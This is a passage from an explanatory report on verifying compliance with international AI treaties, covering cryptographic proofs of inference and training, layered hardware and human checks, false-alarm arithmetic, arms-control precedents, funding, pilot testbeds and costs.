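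However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. At the rate in the table, that would take about five hours. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up even more secrecy for speed, because each of its proofs contains some of the weights and intermediate results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its operator commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one with the same model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to hide the weights, the customer's question and the model's reasoning without changing how companies serve their models, but its results so far come mostly from small models.

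A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a second, slower checking program in Lean as a reference. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to compare the three by hand, and both sides of a treaty would want to do so.

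### Proofs about training

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving that a model produced a given answer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving 85,000 steps, about as many as OPEN-1B's training took, would take 2.4 years for a model that small. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less time, but a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger than the image model.

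In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer instead proves how well the finished model performs. The verifier chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss or its score on a safety test. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the verifier choose the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights.

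Liang and colleagues estimate that this would take 131 seconds on an A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token test. They added up measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer. Such a proof could help show that a declared model meets a rule, but not how much computation or what data was used to train it. As with flexHEGs, a developer could also defeat it by deliberately training the model to do badly.

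The score can reveal secrets even if the proof is perfect. Liang and colleagues suggest treating low loss on a document as a sign that the model has memorised it. A spying verifier could submit a stolen military document as a test question and learn from the score whether the rival had trained on it. To prevent this, the developer would need the right to refuse questions, or a rule that each score covers many documents at once.

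### Abuse and concentrated power

Verification can harm others besides the operator. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power.

Customers have the most to lose from checks on how people use AI. Cankaya's draft includes a sample rule that blacklists uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. An environment that can search conversations for fraud can also search them for political dissent, if whoever controls the list adds it. Cankaya also wants old records kept so that verifiers can re-examine them with newer software, because a cheater then has to fool tests that don't exist yet. But a future government could use the same archive to search years of private conversations for something that was legal at the time.

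Baker and colleagues propose checking only projects that use thousands of chips, which would exempt small companies, universities and individuals. They would use technology that keeps the details confidential, and have both sides vet the monitoring devices and restrict what the devices can do. They are most cautious about checks that can also shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

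Joint approval can protect privacy too. In Cankaya's design, a simple device can check that both sides have signed a program before the auditing environment runs it, so neither could add a search for dissent on its own. But two governments that both wanted such a search could agree to it, and their citizens might never find out. Joint approval also lets a cheating operator stall by refusing to sign any new test that might expose it. An agreement could set a deadline for objections and let a neutral body decide disputes, though both sides would have to trust that body.

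## How the checks fit together and how far they have been tested

Rerunning the computations in an operator's records cannot reveal work the operator left out. A power meter may reveal the missing work, but not which model was involved. Every check has a gap like this, so proposals for verifying a treaty combine several checks.

### Six layers and four questions

Baker and colleagues group the checks into six layers, three of them technical. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together could answer all four questions about an operator, so one complete layer would be enough and the others would be backup.

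| Layer | Is the declared work accurate? | Does it meet the rules? | Does it account for the known site? | Are there hidden sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed certificates for each job | Tests run on the chips, with signed results | Certificates the operator can't withhold | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Comparing traffic with declared jobs | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Searching traffic for undeclared jobs | Tracking chips from factory to disposal |
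| Power meters and other sensors | Rerunning samples | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Compute accounting | Sealed servers that refuse forbidden work |

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each uses the same method for all four questions, since an insider could expose a false declaration as easily as a hidden building.

The layers back each other up least when it comes to hidden sites. Chips and servers that refuse forbidden work are useful only if every chip has the feature, so someone must first find the factories and the older clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that to take people and satellite images, not technology in the chips. But they rate satellite images as a supplement, along with 14 other methods that include financial audits, cameras and workload classification. Each of these methods either can't fully answer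 any of the verification questions or can clearly be evaded.

The people-based layers also protect the technical ones. An operator that wants to defeat a chip's security features needs staff to find a weakness, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into a factory. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally know about an altered design, because design changes need several levels of approval.

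For some rules, the verifier has to answer fewer questions. To enforce a limit on how many chips a state owns, it only has to look for undeclared clusters. To confirm that a company serves customers the model it advertises, it only has to check that the company's declared work is accurate.

### One claim, several checks

One example of a claim to verify, from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is that a cluster ran only inference during the reporting period. Suppose the operator's 8,000 customer-serving chips have their own building, and the operator makes this claim about them for November, when 3,000 of them were actually training a secret model.

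Inspectors first confirm that the building holds 8,000 chips of the declared type and that no power line or data cable bypasses the meters and taps, because the later checks depend on both.

The verifier then has 3,200 sampled answers rerun. All of them pass, because the secret job isn't in the records.

Compute accounting shows that the declared answers cover only 3.6 million of the 5.76 million chip-hours the building had available in November (8,000 chips × 720 hours). The operator now has to explain the other 2.16 million.

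- It could say the 3,000 chips were idle, but power meters would show that they weren't.
- It could invent customers. The invented answers would have to pass through the taps, and a rerun would expose them unless the approved model had really produced them. Producing them would use up the computing time that the operator wanted to hide. Sending genuine answers twice would be cheaper, but it would create duplicates that the verifier can search for.
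- It could say that its software was inefficient. The accounts alone can't easily disprove this, so the verifier needs current probes on the chips, which have detected most disguised training in laboratory tests.

A slow link between groups of chips would also make it much harder for the 3,000 chips to train together.

The claim that this building runs only inference could be true but misleading, because the building could be generating answers for a reinforcement-learning run that finishes elsewhere. A verifier worried about that needs a stricter claim, for example that the building served only outside customers.

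### When several checks are better than one

Suppose three checks each miss a violation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But all three may rely on the same auditing environment, and there may be a 10% chance that the operator has secretly compromised it. With *c* as the chance of such a shared failure, *m* as each check's own miss rate and *k* as the number of checks, the chance of missing the violation is

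*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ᵏ.

That gives 10.7%. A fourth check would lower it only to 10.1%, so the verifier should spend its money on securing the auditing environment instead.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but several share weaknesses, so the six may be closer to three independent checks. Network taps and power sensors both depend on trusted chips to analyse the evidence. A small, carefully vetted team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence.

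*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's working draft, warns that a state could also secretly practise its attacks on a copy of the verification equipment. Cankaya still expects layering to help, because the attacker would have to defeat every layer at the same time on every attempt.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 1% of honest sites a month, and any one can raise the alarm, about 3% of honest sites face an alarm each month. If at least two must flag a site to raise the alarm, the rate falls to 0.03%, but the chance of catching a real violation also falls, from 99% to 90%. These figures again hold only if the checks fail independently.

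### What happens after an alarm

If a sampled answer fails its rerun, the operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the auditing software may have misclassified an unusual case. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon cause the agreement to collapse, but an operator that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction has less reason to fear detection. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and having the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

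Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the verifier would investigate the suspicious area more intensively. In the example, it could raise the number of samples from 3,200 to 30,000, which would give it a 95% chance of finding a false record even if only one in 10,000 were false. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear site's entire stock counted again.

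The next step requires the operator to give up some secrecy. The auditing environment could release more than a pass or fail result, or people could examine the records directly. The operator's own employees would do this first, since some may already have access through a whistleblower programme. The verifier's inspectors would see the code only as a last resort.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the chips while it investigates. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, shutting down 8,000 chips would cost about $384,000 a day, and shutting down a site with a million chips would cost $48 million a day. Partial penalties are also possible, and would discourage an operator from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish fully.

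The verifier also has to work out whether to blame the customer, the cloud provider or the government. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations. A government should notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign verifier does, so its failure to report it would suggest that it was involved.

### Lessons from arms-control inspections

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union placed inspectors on each other's territory to check compliance with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Network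 taps would also monitor what leaves a site, but a model's weights are harder to catch than a missile because they fit on a hard drive.

By contrast, about 100 international officials at an organisation in The Hague enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention on behalf of all its members. A member that suspects another of misusing a site can also request a challenge inspection there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. For AI, they would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

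Triggering inspections automatically would remove the political obstacle, but false alarms would then lead to needless inspections. If a check had a false-alarm rate of 1% per site per month, 500 honest sites would face five needless inspections a month on average. An automatic trigger would therefore need either a much lower false-alarm rate or agreement between several checks.

In a database covering 33 treaties, agreements between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Agreements among many states used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-state agreements did. An institution that inspected AI would struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

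*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. The INF Treaty scored 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification procedure, scored 19. The researchers chose how to weight the factors, so small differences in score mean little. They conclude that politics explains the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The strongest systems came from rivals equally able to demand access from each other. This is mildly encouraging for a US-China agreement, but the researchers expect deep access to be harder to justify for AI than it was for missiles.

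### Early warning or a record of every job

Researchers disagree about how much detail a verifier needs. Cankaya's draft argues that overall figures, such as the computation used to train a model or the share of chips used for inference, are not enough to show whether an operator is following the rules. It calls for evidence tied to individual jobs, so that the operator can't pass off one job as another.

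Others would accept coarser evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, suggests that less detail can be an advantage between states that fear losing commercial secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on electricity data, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. On-site inspections would supplement these, either as routine visits to the most important sites or in response to an anomaly or a member state's request. Baker and colleagues accept sizeable errors in the early years of an agreement, while the computing power an operator could hide within those errors is still too small to be dangerous.

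Which side is right depends largely on the rule. If two states agree to stop all training, a power meter that detects a large run may be enough to send inspectors to the right building. If they agree that every new model must pass a safety test before release, the verifier has to know which model each chip ran, which power readings can't show. The detailed approach also needs network taps and auditing environments, which aren't ready. The verifier could therefore start with coarse evidence and later use it to help decide which jobs to examine closely.

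### Who does the work and who pays

The field is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop on treaty verification in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The roughly 40 participants mostly agreed that the first thing to build is a system in which an operator declares its jobs and a verifier checks them, using devices added to existing data centres and a separate cluster that can release very little information.

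Participants disagreed about whether a working system would change political decisions. Some thought it would answer the main argument for racing ahead, which is that rivals can't be trusted to slow down. Others thought governments were speeding up because they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and that better verification alone would not change their minds. Cankaya also found that the field was short of money and skilled people, and described a Chinese research community working on treaty verification as "essentially nonexistent". This is a serious weakness because both countries would have to trust the technology.

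The workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety on 17 May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the methods they discussed were not ready to deploy at scale. Proving which version of a model is running attracted particular interest, because current methods can probably do it and companies have their own reasons to want it.

Much of the known funding comes from philanthropy. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms only partly meant for verification. IFP has called for a publicly backed programme modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government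 to support tools for pacing AI development.

Private investors are also interested. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid Computing, which has fifteen employees, completed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026. The company offers to prove where a customer's AI model runs. Demand for this service may pay for technology that a treaty could use, but customers have little reason to pay for finding a government's secret training run.

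### Pilots and status grades

Amodo, the engineering firm behind the memory-wipe tests, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with the token-by-token comparison that Karvonen and colleagues developed for reruns. Amodo also publishes a status report on the field, which Lucid Computing summarises as showing significant progress on the algorithms but not on most of what is needed to turn them into a working system. Amodo grades four areas as not on track: the security of the computers that rerun work, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Independent attackers have not started trying to defeat recomputation.

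Lucid Computing is setting up a testbed to fill some of these gaps. It will add verification equipment to two eight-chip H100 servers at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A separate device in the cluster compares signed power readings, network measurements and attestations with the operator's list of jobs, then issues a signed receipt.

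The institute decides how to attack the system and doesn't show Lucid the plan in advance. The attackers will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. The two sides agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. The institute's independence matters because Lucid and Amodo both build the products they are testing, and Amodo's grades also support the case for more of the kind of work it does.

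Lucid has set itself 18 months and four targets:

- estimate computation from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks;
- detect an unauthorised move of the chips;
- detect network traffic above an approved limit;
- fix every serious security flaw found during the tests.

The first target is modest because at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 10,000 chips, more than enough for a secret training run. None of the targets sets a detection rate for hidden training or a limit on false alarms. Lucid states that the system is not fit for a treaty. The system can't check undeclared chips, and nobody has worked out how to expand such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips.

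Another pilot tested whether outsiders can examine a model without seeing its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, put unused safety-test questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed environment on Google's hardware. Google didn't see the questions beforehand, and the institute didn't see the weights. The pilot is useful progress on checking whether a declared model meets a rule, but it relied on attestation from hardware that Google controlled, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

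### Time and cost

Estimates of how soon verification could be ready differ mainly because they cover different things.

| What would be ready | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Taps and auditing environments at existing sites | Weeks or months to install (a design goal) | Cankaya |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
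| Checks between states on data-centre computation | About five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Computation meters built into most chips | Five and a half to eight years | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Cankaya's figure is a target for the design once engineers have finished and tested it, not a forecast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable, but the mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature.

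Costs depend on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Cankaya wants equipment added to existing chips to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the same 4 million chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion.

Shutting data centres down may cost even more than fitting them with verification equipment. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the equipment would let them start up again. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $960 million a day. Fitting all of them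 with verification equipment would cost about $6 billion at Cankaya's lower target, which is less than the cost of a week's shutdown.
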